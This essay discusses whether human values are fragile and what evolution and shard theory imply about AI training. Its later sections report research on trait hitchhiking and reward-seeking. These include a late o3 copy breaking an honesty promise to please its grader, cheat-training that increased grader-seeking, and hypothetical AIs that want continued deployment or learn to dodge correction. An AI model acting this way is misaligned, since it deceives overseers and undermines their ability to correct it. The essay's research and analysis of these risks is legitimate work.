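*Value is Fragile* (2009) considers minds that have inherited all of human value except one part. A mind without boredom, our desire not to do the same thing over and over, might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that didn't care whether its feelings were about anything real would enjoy the sense of helping friends without helping anybody. A mind that didn't value conscious experience might make real discoveries that nobody was there to enjoy, though Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether this is possible. He thinks that a future without a detailed inheritance from human morality would contain almost nothing of worth. It would probably be dull, which would disappoint people who hope for something alien and wonderful.

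Yudkowsky argued that an intelligent being could explore without boredom, by weighing the likely gain from trying something new against repeating the best option found so far. He was answering some readers who thought any intelligent being would need boredom, because one that never tried anything new would never learn. Suppose a mind has a million days left, and repeating its favourite experience is worth 10 points a day. A day of searching scores nothing but might turn up an experience worth 11. If the chance of success is one in a thousand, the mind should search, because it gives up 10 points to gain about 1,000 on average. Once the chance falls below one in a hundred thousand, it should stop searching and repeat its favourite from then on. A human would get tired of it, because for us repetition itself spoils the experience.

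A mind can be intelligent without having our kind of boredom. Its future wouldn't necessarily be monotonous, since a mind with rivals or hard problems might keep finding useful things to learn for a very long time.

Yudkowsky says that more than one omission would be fatal on its own, but not that every omission would be. Eleven days earlier, in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), he had put sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a short list of the most important human qualities. He called making such a list a fool's errand, but added that we might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved just these few things. That is hard to reconcile with the need for a detailed inheritance. If three qualities might be enough for friendship, a future could lose much of the complexity of human value and still be worth something.

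Complexity and fragility are also different properties. A telephone number is simple, yet one wrong digit makes it useless, while a large choir is complex but can lose a tenor and still sing well. Fragility depends on how the parts combine. If a future's worth is the sum of ten components worth up to ten points each, a future that lacks one of them can still score ninety. If the components multiply, a zero anywhere makes the total zero. Boredom seems to work more like multiplication, because the millionth replay of a day adds very little, however beautiful the day was. A sense of humour may work more like addition, so that losing it would lower the total without reducing it to zero.

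A more general argument for fragility comes from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith reconstructs the version for extreme cases. Two goals can agree closely over ordinary choices, but a powerful optimizer searches a much larger range, where they may diverge. The best outcome by one standard may then be no better than a random outcome by the other. For example, students who spend more time in the library usually get better marks, but a student who maximized that time would never sleep, and their marks would suffer.

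Carlsmith doesn't think this argument proves that a goal has to be exactly right. It still needs an account of when the agreement breaks down and why. He also cites Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI and argues that Yudkowsky's examples are very particular kinds of small difference. Removing boredom entirely is a drastic change even if it is only one item on a list, and we can learn little from it about a mind that gets bored slightly less easily than we do.

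Later writers often treated complexity and fragility as a single premise. An online introduction from 2012, *value is complex and fragile*, combines the two in its title and retells the Outcome Pump story. The more academic *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) draws on moral philosophy and the psychology of motivation to argue that human values are complex and hard to specify. This supports the claim that values are complex, but the claim that they are fragile depends on the separate argument about how their parts combine.

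### Values with an accidental origin

Hanson wrote in the comments on *Value is Fragile* that he had read all of Yudkowsky's essays and still disagreed with their grand conclusion. He asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce values like ours, or whether good values were unlikely only from now on. Evolution produced love and curiosity without anyone steering it toward them, so why should the next stage go so badly if nobody steers it?

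Yudkowsky referred him to *The Gift We Give to Tomorrow* (2008), a dialogue about how an unloving process could produce creatures who love. One speaker is amazed that natural selection, which lets elephants starve when their teeth run out, created mothers, friends and artists. The other explains how selection could have favoured each of them. The first still finds it amazing that we ended up praising love rather than hate. The other replies that we naturally approve of the outcome, because we judge it by values that the same process gave us. They agree to call it a moral miracle, meaning that it is astonishing by our moral standards but unsurprising as a physical event.

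This answers Hanson's question without appealing to luck. Creatures with quite different values would have been just as pleased with theirs, so our approval of our own is no evidence that unguided processes tend to produce good values. We have no similar reason to expect to approve of what comes next. Hanson could still reply that our descendants will start from our values and change gradually, which might leave much that we would recognize.

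The dialogue also defends keeping values that arose by accident. Love must have come from something that wasn't love, just as the first living thing had no living parents. One speaker explains that people probably find flowers beautiful because flowers were a sign of fertile land. He says he enjoys the flower no less for knowing this, and enjoys the story too. Anyone who tries to defend beauty from first principles will end up appealing to another value, which has its own history.

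This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a value is worthless because it is an unintended product of evolution, since that person's standard of worth must have come from somewhere too. But it would defend cruelty and hatred of outsiders equally well, and the dialogue concedes that people aren't always nice. We can condemn hatred in the name of sympathy or fairness, but we can't judge all our values at once from outside them. The argument would also do little to persuade someone with different values. Carlsmith describes the aliens in Yudkowsky's story "Three Worlds Collide", who eat their own suffering children and whose word for "good" means eating children. They could give almost the same account of where their values came from to defend them.

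### Street's dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street had already asked whether evolved values could match moral truths that don't depend on anyone's values. The paper challenges realists, who believe in such truths. Street assumes that natural selection strongly influenced what people value. For instance, most people think they should return favours and have more reason to help their own children than a stranger's, which we would expect if selection shaped these judgements.

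If selection's influence on our values had nothing to do with the moral truth, as a realist might say, we would have to be extremely lucky to end up near that truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides decide your course. Careful reflection wouldn't correct the error, because we test each moral judgement against others that selection also shaped.

A realist could say instead that selection favoured ancestors who grasped the moral truth. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better. Parents who felt they had reason to feed their children fed them, and so left more descendants, whether or not they really had such a reason. This explains the judgement without assuming moral facts that are independent of what creatures value. It also doesn't need to show why perceiving such facts would help anyone reproduce. Street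 concludes that realists should accept that what is valuable depends on what creatures value.

Some realists, including David Enoch, have tried to show that the match needn't be a coincidence. If survival is at least somewhat good, then selection pushed us toward things that really are good by making us value what helped us survive. Street objects that this relies on the judgement that survival is good, which is one of the judgements in doubt. Realists can answer that we have to start from some judgement, just as we rely on our eyes when we test our eyesight. The dilemma makes it hard to see how we would know independent moral truths, but it doesn't prove that there are none.

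The speaker in *The Gift We Give to Tomorrow* makes a similar argument, saying it would be "far too much coincidence" if a great light in the stars also declared that flowers were beautiful. Neither Street nor Yudkowsky concludes that we should stop valuing things. A commenter on *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* (2010) noticed that rejecting realism fits well with complexity of value, because values that depend on human beings can be as complicated as human beings.

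It also matters for fragility. Carlsmith points out that if reason could perceive moral truths, we should expect sufficiently intelligent aliens and AIs to agree with us about morality, as they would about mathematics. A mind that had lost boredom or sympathy might then work out that it should regain them. If Street is right, it has no such truth to discover. Yudkowsky likewise says that a universe that had lost our values would contain nothing that wanted them back.

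### How different can people be?

Carlsmith calls Yudkowsky's outlook deep atheism because it distrusts Nature and intelligence as well as God. Intelligence can help you get what you want, but your deepest aims have to come from what Carlsmith calls the heart. He thinks the pessimism about everything else depends partly on your values. If a good world is like a sandcastle, shaking a box of sand will almost never make one, but nearly any arrangement of sand will do if a good world only has to be free of suffering. Someone who cared only about preventing suffering might not object to Yudkowsky's standard example of a ruined future, a universe that an AI has filled with paperclips.

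In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith applies the argument for fragility to people. If slightly different values would ruin the future when pursued to the extreme, the differences between human beings should ruin it too. Some of his friends see nothing wrong with endless repetition or with life in an experience machine, two of Yudkowsky's examples of ruin. Utilitarians who want to maximize happiness have much in common with those who want only to minimize suffering, yet with unlimited power one group would fill the universe with bliss and the other would empty it. Two people who both wanted bliss might still define it slightly differently. Taken far enough, the argument would leave you unable to trust anyone else with the future, or even yourself after a good book had changed your values.

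Carlsmith says this isn't Yudkowsky's view. People might come to agree if they all reflected carefully, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that so far lacks a defence. In a related complaint, Hanson accuses people who worry about AI of treating it as an outsider and of wanting too much control over the values of the future, when by default future humans will also have values unlike ours. Carlsmith finds parts of this implausible, but thinks it points to a real discomfort. He expects that a great many people, given complete power, would still make a far better future than one full of paperclips. If so, some large differences in values wouldn't ruin the future, and anyone arguing that values are fragile has to explain which differences would.

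## The dispute over what evolution shows about training AI

Fragile values would be a problem for AI only if training tends to produce values that developers didn't intend. People who argue that it does usually cite evolution as a precedent.

Developers train a modern AI system by scoring what a network of adjustable numbers produces and letting an algorithm shift the numbers toward whatever scores better. They don't write its aims in by hand. Natural selection also worked by a single standard, reproductive success, and people ended up wanting sweets, friends and music. By analogy, training an AI for one goal may produce a system that pursues other goals that coincided with it during training. People might not notice the difference until the system gained new options, as humans did with contraception.

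One precedent shows that this can happen, but not how likely it is or how far the system's aims would be from the intended ones. Both depend on how closely training resembles evolution.

### Ice cream and bear fat

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the current version of the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. In chapter 4 they imagine aliens who have studied how humans evolved. The aliens know that our taste buds reward fat and sugar because our ancestors needed energy, and perhaps that we crave salt. They could reasonably expect us to love raw bear fat covered with honey and sprinkled with salt flakes, but they wouldn't predict ice cream. In the same way, they argue, you could know exactly how developers had trained an AI and still not know what it would want.

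The blog post *I ate bear fat, to prove a point* (2025) tested the example. The blogger bought a jar of rendered fat, to avoid the parasites in raw fat, and served it with honey and salt to about ten people at a gathering of bloggers. Of the six who filled in a survey, three preferred ice cream, two preferred the bear fat, and one gave both ten out of ten. Both foods averaged 8.5. The blogger admits that people who volunteer to eat bear fat are a very biased sample, and still thinks the argument has some merit, since shops sell ice cream and not bear fat.

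Yudkowsky's example of honey, animal fat and salt began as a reader's correction. He used to describe ice cream as a mixture of sugar, fat and salt beyond anything our ancestors could get, until the reader pointed out that they had all three ingredients. He suspected that some of his followers were so determined to prove him wrong that they had talked themselves into liking the honey mixture.

Another reader pointed out that if people really do prefer bear fat, and eat ice cream only because cows are easier to farm than bears, they would switch to the food the aliens had predicted as they became richer and more capable. This is more awkward for Yudkowsky's argument, because he expects an AI to do the reverse, looking predictable while it is weak and becoming strange once it can get whatever it wants. The same reader thought the argument survived, since neither food is the best possible one.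 People who could engineer any food, and their own taste buds, would probably choose something much odder than either.

The aliens may also have given up too easily. One commenter argued that a few minutes' thought would rule out bears, which are hard to farm, and favour milk, whose fat is dispersed in water, which makes it easier to digest in quantity than pure fat. Others replied that this reasoning is much easier when you already know about ice cream. The commenter partly agreed, and said that the explanations came from knowing about farming and digestion today, not from reasoning forward from the Stone Age. But developers can also watch what happens during training, so they don't have to foresee the final result, provided that they can see what the next stage will bring and can stop in time.

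This is a better objection than the survey, because it concerns what developers need to know. Even if developers can't predict an AI's final tastes from its training, they could still catch a bad taste early and train it away. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think this will work with a superintelligence, because it could prevent anyone from correcting it after even one serious mistake. Knowing whether ice cream was predictable wouldn't settle whether they are right. Another commenter wrote that the argument about AI requires only that preferences be "godshatter-like enough", and thought they obviously were.

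### Learning within a lifetime

Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, thought evolution was the wrong process to compare with AI training. He and Alex Turner, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, developed an alternative called shard theory. The essay series *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022) sets out the theory and includes Pope's "Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

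Pope objects that evolution shaped minds only indirectly, through genomes. A human genome has about three billion letters, far too few to specify the hundred trillion or so connections in a brain. It builds a brain that can learn and a reward system that responds to things like sugar and smiles, and the person's values form as the brain learns. Training an AI directly changes the network's connections, a little at a time, in response to what the network has just done, which is much more like a child learning than a species evolving. AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI alignment, introduced Pope's approach as focusing on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime.

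The theory's basic unit is the shard, an influence on decisions that becomes active in particular situations. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) explains it with the example of a friend's smile. You tell a joke, your friend smiles, and your brain's reward system responds. Your brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to see the friend or to tell the joke. After enough repetitions, you have a friendship shard, which pulls you toward your friend when you get the chance. A shard that leads to more reward grows stronger. According to LessWrong's entry *shard theory*, shards in a large network may become sophisticated enough to negotiate with one another, which could explain why people break resolutions and why they change their values after moral reflection.

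The name recalls the "thousand shards of desire" in *Thou Art Godshatter*, though the resemblance doesn't prove that Pope and Turner took it from there. Their shards also differ from Yudkowsky's, which are desires that natural selection left in the whole species, such as the taste for sugar. Pope and Turner's shards form separately in each person, so two people with the same reward system could end up with quite different shards because they had different childhoods.

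In the essay "Reward is not the optimization target", Turner argues that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some of its actions, doesn't generally produce a system that wants reward. Some theorems seem to imply the opposite for a learner that keeps a table of how good each situation is. If one distant situation carries an enormous reward, the situations next to it gain value, then the ones next to those, until the learner heads for the reward from anywhere. Turner points out that if this applied to people, their learning algorithms could force them to become drug addicts. But a person who never tries heroin never gets the reward that would reinforce taking it, and someone who cares about family or work has a reason not to try it.

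Comparing AI training to childhood instead of evolution still leaves a gap between what a process rewards and what the learner comes to want. According to shard theory, the brain reinforces thoughts that lead to reward, and the person ends up caring about friends. An AI that formed its values in this way would also want things other than its reward. But the gap looks smaller and less worrying in the case of childhood. Someone who learned from smiles to care about a friend has acquired a value quite close to what the reward system was responding to, whereas selection never produced a general wish to spread one's genes.

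Pope's objection also makes developers' position look better than evolution's. Natural selection could respond to contraception only over later generations. Developers choose what a model learns from, and they can check its behaviour at any time, change the reward and train it again.

### Soares against shard theory

Soares had already argued that human kindness depended on the particular way our ancestors evolved, and he extended the argument to the other shards that Pope and Turner hoped to produce. If selection favoured cooperation, kindness was only one way to get it, and a mind with a different design might cooperate because it had calculated the benefits. Similarly, an AI rewarded for making people smile could learn to do so without acquiring anything like friendship.

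He took Turner's plan for a "diamond maximizer" as his main example. Diamonds are much easier to define than human welfare, so anyone who can't train an AI to care about diamonds shouldn't expect to train one to care about people. Turner proposed rewarding an AI in situations involving diamonds until it had a strong diamond shard, and then letting it become more capable.

Soares replied that training only on diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot that steers toward diamonds. To make it think, developers would have to give it harder problems, and the rewards for solving them would also strengthen aims unrelated to diamonds. Even its diamond shard might be a liking for glittering stones, or for being near diamonds whether or not it made any more.

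A defender of shard theory can answer that children also get rewards for solving puzzles, winning games and eating, and still grow up to love their friends, so shards can last without being pure. But children learn with a reward system that selection refined over millions of years, among adults who have the same one. Their example shows that learning can produce love, but not which rewards developers should use. Soares has good reason to doubt that developers could design a reward system that worked as well for friendship.

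Some critics thought that shard theory also understated the role of genes. Turner had argued that the genome can't directly specify human values and biases, because it can't specify where in a brain a concept such as "friend" will form. Critics answered that twin studies and other genetic evidence show that differences between people in biases and abilities are partly heritable. The two claims are largely compatible. Genes could make one child find company more rewarding than another does, and the first child would probably develop a stronger friendship shard without any gene for friendship. But heritability does mean that experience can't fully explain a person's values, so two children who had exactly the same experiences might still grow up to care about different things.

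A more basic complaint was that nobody could identify a shard. One reader asked how many neurons a shard contains, whether that number changes, and whether neurons move between shards during training. Another replied that a mathematical description would probably answer these questions. Without one, it is hard to say what observation would count against the theory, since almost any behaviour might come from some combination of shards.

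### Fitness as a measure and status as a goal

Kaj Sotala, who writes about psychology and AI, objects that fitness is a measure of selection, not its target. In a cold climate, selection favours thick fur, and fitness describes how well the thick-furred animals' genes spread. If the climate warms, selection may favour thin fur. On this view, our ancestors' environment favoured many particular traits, such as a taste for ripe fruit and care for children, and people have those traits, so they are not the result of a failed attempt to give them a single goal.

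This objection is close to a point Yudkowsky accepted in 2007, that evolution has no goals. But the objection also applies to AI. The reward in training is a number that determines which behaviour the algorithm strengthens, and nothing guarantees that the system will adopt the number, or the developers' reason for choosing it, as its goal. If selection gives us only the traits that did well in past conditions, we should expect the same of training. Those traits may misfire in new conditions, as the taste for sugar did.

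Sotala's point does show one real difference between evolution and AI training. Conditions on Earth kept changing, so selection kept favouring different traits. A developer can hold the reward fixed while varying the situations, or reward the same behaviour in thousands of settings. That could teach a system what the settings have in common, though this may not be what the developer intended.

Eli Tyre (2024) pointed to the desire for status as a goal that evolution seems to have instilled thoroughly in people. They pursue status through academic citations and online followers, which their distant ancestors had never heard of, and drop a fashion once it stops impressing anyone. In this respect they resemble Yudkowsky's imaginary fitness-maximizer, who drops whatever no longer increases fitness.

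The difference may be that our ancestors could recognize status but had no concept of inclusive fitness. Selection could attach a reward to status because their brains already represented it. This is encouraging for developers, because a language model is trained on text about honesty, helpfulness and human welfare before anyone starts rewarding it. Yudkowsky's explanation of why people don't maximize fitness depended partly on early brains being too limited for such a goal, and that limit doesn't apply to a large language model.

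But evolution selected for reproductive success, and status only went along with it. In Kaplan's theory, people now pursue status at the expense of having children. So the example shows that selection can give a creature a flexible, lasting goal, but it doesn't show whether the goal will be the one a developer wants. The argument also risks being circular. Nobody specified in advance what evolution should teach people about status, and we work out what status is partly by looking at what people pursue, so they could hardly have failed to learn to pursue it.

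### Traits that training carries along

In 2026 researchers began to use the mathematics of evolution to describe training. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) studied reinforcement learning in language models and derived an equation that George Price published for natural selection in 1970.

Give every possible response a score *s* for some trait, such as agreeing with the user. The trait's level, *T*, is the average score over everything the model might answer. After a training step, some responses are more likely than before and others less. The ratio of a response's new probability to its old one is its weight, *ω*. The change in the average is then

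Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*) + E[*ω* Δ*s*].

The first term is the covariance of the weight and the trait, which is positive if responses with the trait tend to become more likely. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user, and a training step multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.2 and of the rest by 0.8. The covariance is 0.1, and agreement rises from 50 to 60 percent. The second term covers changes in the scores themselves, which in biology occur when offspring differ from their parents. It is zero for a trait judged from the text alone, such as flattery, because the same text gets the same score whichever version of the model wrote it.

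This equation doesn't include the reason a response became more likely, so a trait can spread because it tends to occur in high-scoring responses, even if the reward has nothing to do with it. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. They first tested it in a small artificial system with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions per prompt, where they could calculate everything exactly. The trait had no effect on the reward, but it spread when they made it more common among good actions and declined when they made it more common among bad ones.

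Then they trained a small language model of about half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint, which was an answer another person had suggested. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Each run had 100 training steps, and the hints were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the run. To measure how much the model relied on hints, they gave it 512 questions with two different wrong hints and compared how often it chose a given wrong answer with and without the matching hint.

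Models trained on hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in the test. The equation's estimates closely matched the measured change.

This result parallels the sugar example. With four options, a guess is right a quarter of the time, so a model that can't reliably do the arithmetic does better by following a hint that is right half the time. Following the hint went along with reward in training, and the model kept following it when it was always wrong. The experiment is direct evidence that a process that rewards one thing can strengthen another that merely accompanies it, which is the part of the analogy that needs no comparison with humans. However, the half-billion-parameter model had especially much to gain from the hint, and a model that could do the arithmetic easily would have gained less.

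Although the equation comes from biology, it follows from the definition of an average and holds for any process that makes some responses more likely and others less. Learning in childhood would obey it too, so it can't be used to rebut Pope's objection that training is more like childhood than like evolution. It also can't be used to predict which traits will go along with reward. Researchers have to find that out for each kind of training.

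### Testing for reward-seeking

Trying to get reward might be one trait that goes along with reward almost everywhere in training. A reward-seeker is a model that thinks about what its grader (the automated process that scores its answers) will approve, and lets this guide what it does. It would be the opposite of godshatter, because training would have produced something like Yudkowsky's fitness-maximizer, a mind that had adopted the selection criterion itself as its goal.

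As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that cares about the grader behaves the same way in training as one that cares about the developers' wishes. To tell them apart, as with human motives, researchers need cases in which the two would behave differently. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, created such cases by changing what a model believed.

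The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and related problems. It wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles, memos and training manuals. In one set, the grader prefers one style of computer code and users prefer another. In a second set, the preferences are reversed. The team trained one copy of the model on each set and compared how the copies wrote code. If both copies use the style their documents say the grader prefers, the model is favoring the grader's preference over the users'. The documents describe only these preferences, never how an AI behaves, so the model has no example to imitate.

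An earlier version of the test, in which the documents described only one party's wishes, had failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored a certain style, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style. The improved test describes two parties with conflicting wishes, which rules out this inference. Højmark and colleagues then checked it on three models, one trained to please the grader, one the users and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time.

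They applied the method to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later copies sided more with the grader against users, leadership or the law. Their preferences in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little.

In another test, the model has promised a supervisor that it will be honest, then finds that it can complete its task only by breaking that promise. After reading that the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, a late copy of o3 broke the promise 87 percent of the time. When the documents reversed these preferences, it did so 9 percent of the time. For an earlier copy, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

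Højmark and colleagues measure such gaps in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it doesn't, because a difference in percentages can't grow much near 0 or 100. The gap in log-odds is about 4.2 for the late copy and 0.75 for the early one.

Late in training, the model changed its behavior when it was given new information about the grader. A fitness-maximizer would adapt in the same way, but a craving for sugar would not. On this task, the model therefore looks more like an agent pursuing a goal than a collection of older drives. It could represent its grader from the start, as our ancestors could represent status, so training could build on that ability.

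However, the results don't show that reward was all the model wanted. The tests covered coding and closely related tasks, and Højmark and colleagues say that reward-seeking may vary with the situation. A model could think about graders when it writes code and about the user's feelings when it chats. In shard theory, reward-seeking would be one shard among several, active where training had most often rewarded it. The method also can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that wants approval to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding further training.

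Both sets of documents also had the side effect of making the early copy break its promise much less often, probably because reading so much about honesty brought the subject to mind. After reading that the grader rewards completing the task, the late copy broke its promise about as often as it had before it had read anything. This would make sense if it had already assumed that the grader rewarded little else.

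Reward-seeking would do little to reassure anyone worried by Yudkowsky's analogy. A model with one clear aim might be easier to understand than a model with a thousand, but that aim would still not be the one its developers intended. They wanted honest work, and the late copy lied more readily when it thought lying would score well. A reward-seeker would also be hard to correct. Developers normally train against a bad habit by lowering the score for it, and a reward-seeker can respond by learning when the grader is likely to penalize the habit.

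Training a model to cheat on tests made the effect stronger. In the open model gpt-oss-120b, the average shift in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points before such training and 86 afterward. The training apparently made the model attend to the grader's preferences in general, since the tests measured matters such as coding style that had nothing to do with cheating.

### Why one drive might win

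*Physics of RL*, an online essay with a simple mathematical model, proposes that the variety of the training affects whether it produces a collection of habits or a single pursuit of reward. A pattern of thought that goes along with high reward becomes more common, and a general pattern has more opportunities to do so. If there are a hundred kinds of task, each with its own trick, then each trick is reinforced in only one kind, while asking what the grader wants may help a little in all hundred.

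In that model, reward-seeking can win even if it starts out very rare, as long as the training is varied enough. The boundary between winning and losing is roughly a straight line when initial rarity and training variety are both plotted on logarithmic scales. So if reward-seeking needed three times as much variety to win when it started out ten times rarer, it would need about nine times as much when it started out a hundred times rarer.

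This could explain why people and AI models might turn out differently despite the mathematics they share. Our ancestors also faced varied problems, but none could have asked what would spread their genes, so selection never had that pattern of thought to strengthen. Language models can generate reasoning about their graders before reinforcement learning begins, even if they rarely do.

Variety would also help any other general strategy, including the one developers hope for. A model that tried to work out what its users wanted would do well on most tasks. It would score lower than a reward-seeking model only where the grader's scores don't match what users want, for example when a model could cheat by exploiting a flaw in a program's test. If that is right, the number of flawed graders may matter as much as the variety of the tasks.

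Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research and published on 3 December 2026, offers a more general framework for such questions. Its method, "trait selection decomposition", quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers tested it on several training set-ups and models, and hope it will replace mostly verbal arguments like those about evolution and shards. Someone who predicts scattered drives and someone who predicts reward-seeking could now measure how strongly a given kind of training favours each.

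Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should also take seriously AIs with similar but distinct motives. The typical reward-seeker wants a high score on its current task. Another AI might, for instance, want its developers to keep using it. It would behave differently from a reward-seeker when a low score now would help it later. Such an AI would be even closer to Yudkowsky's fitness-maximizer, because it would want whatever lets it survive selection.

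The evidence that reinforcement learning produces any of this is still thin outside OpenAI's models. A day after Apollo published its framework, vigji (2026) reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* an attempt to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released copies from before and after its reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform, its graders may have had fewer flaws, or the model may have been less able to reason about them. The two models differ in too many ways to tell which explanation is right. Testing the idea about variety would require training the same model twice with the same amount of computing, once on a narrow range of tasks and once on a wide one, and measuring the effect in both.
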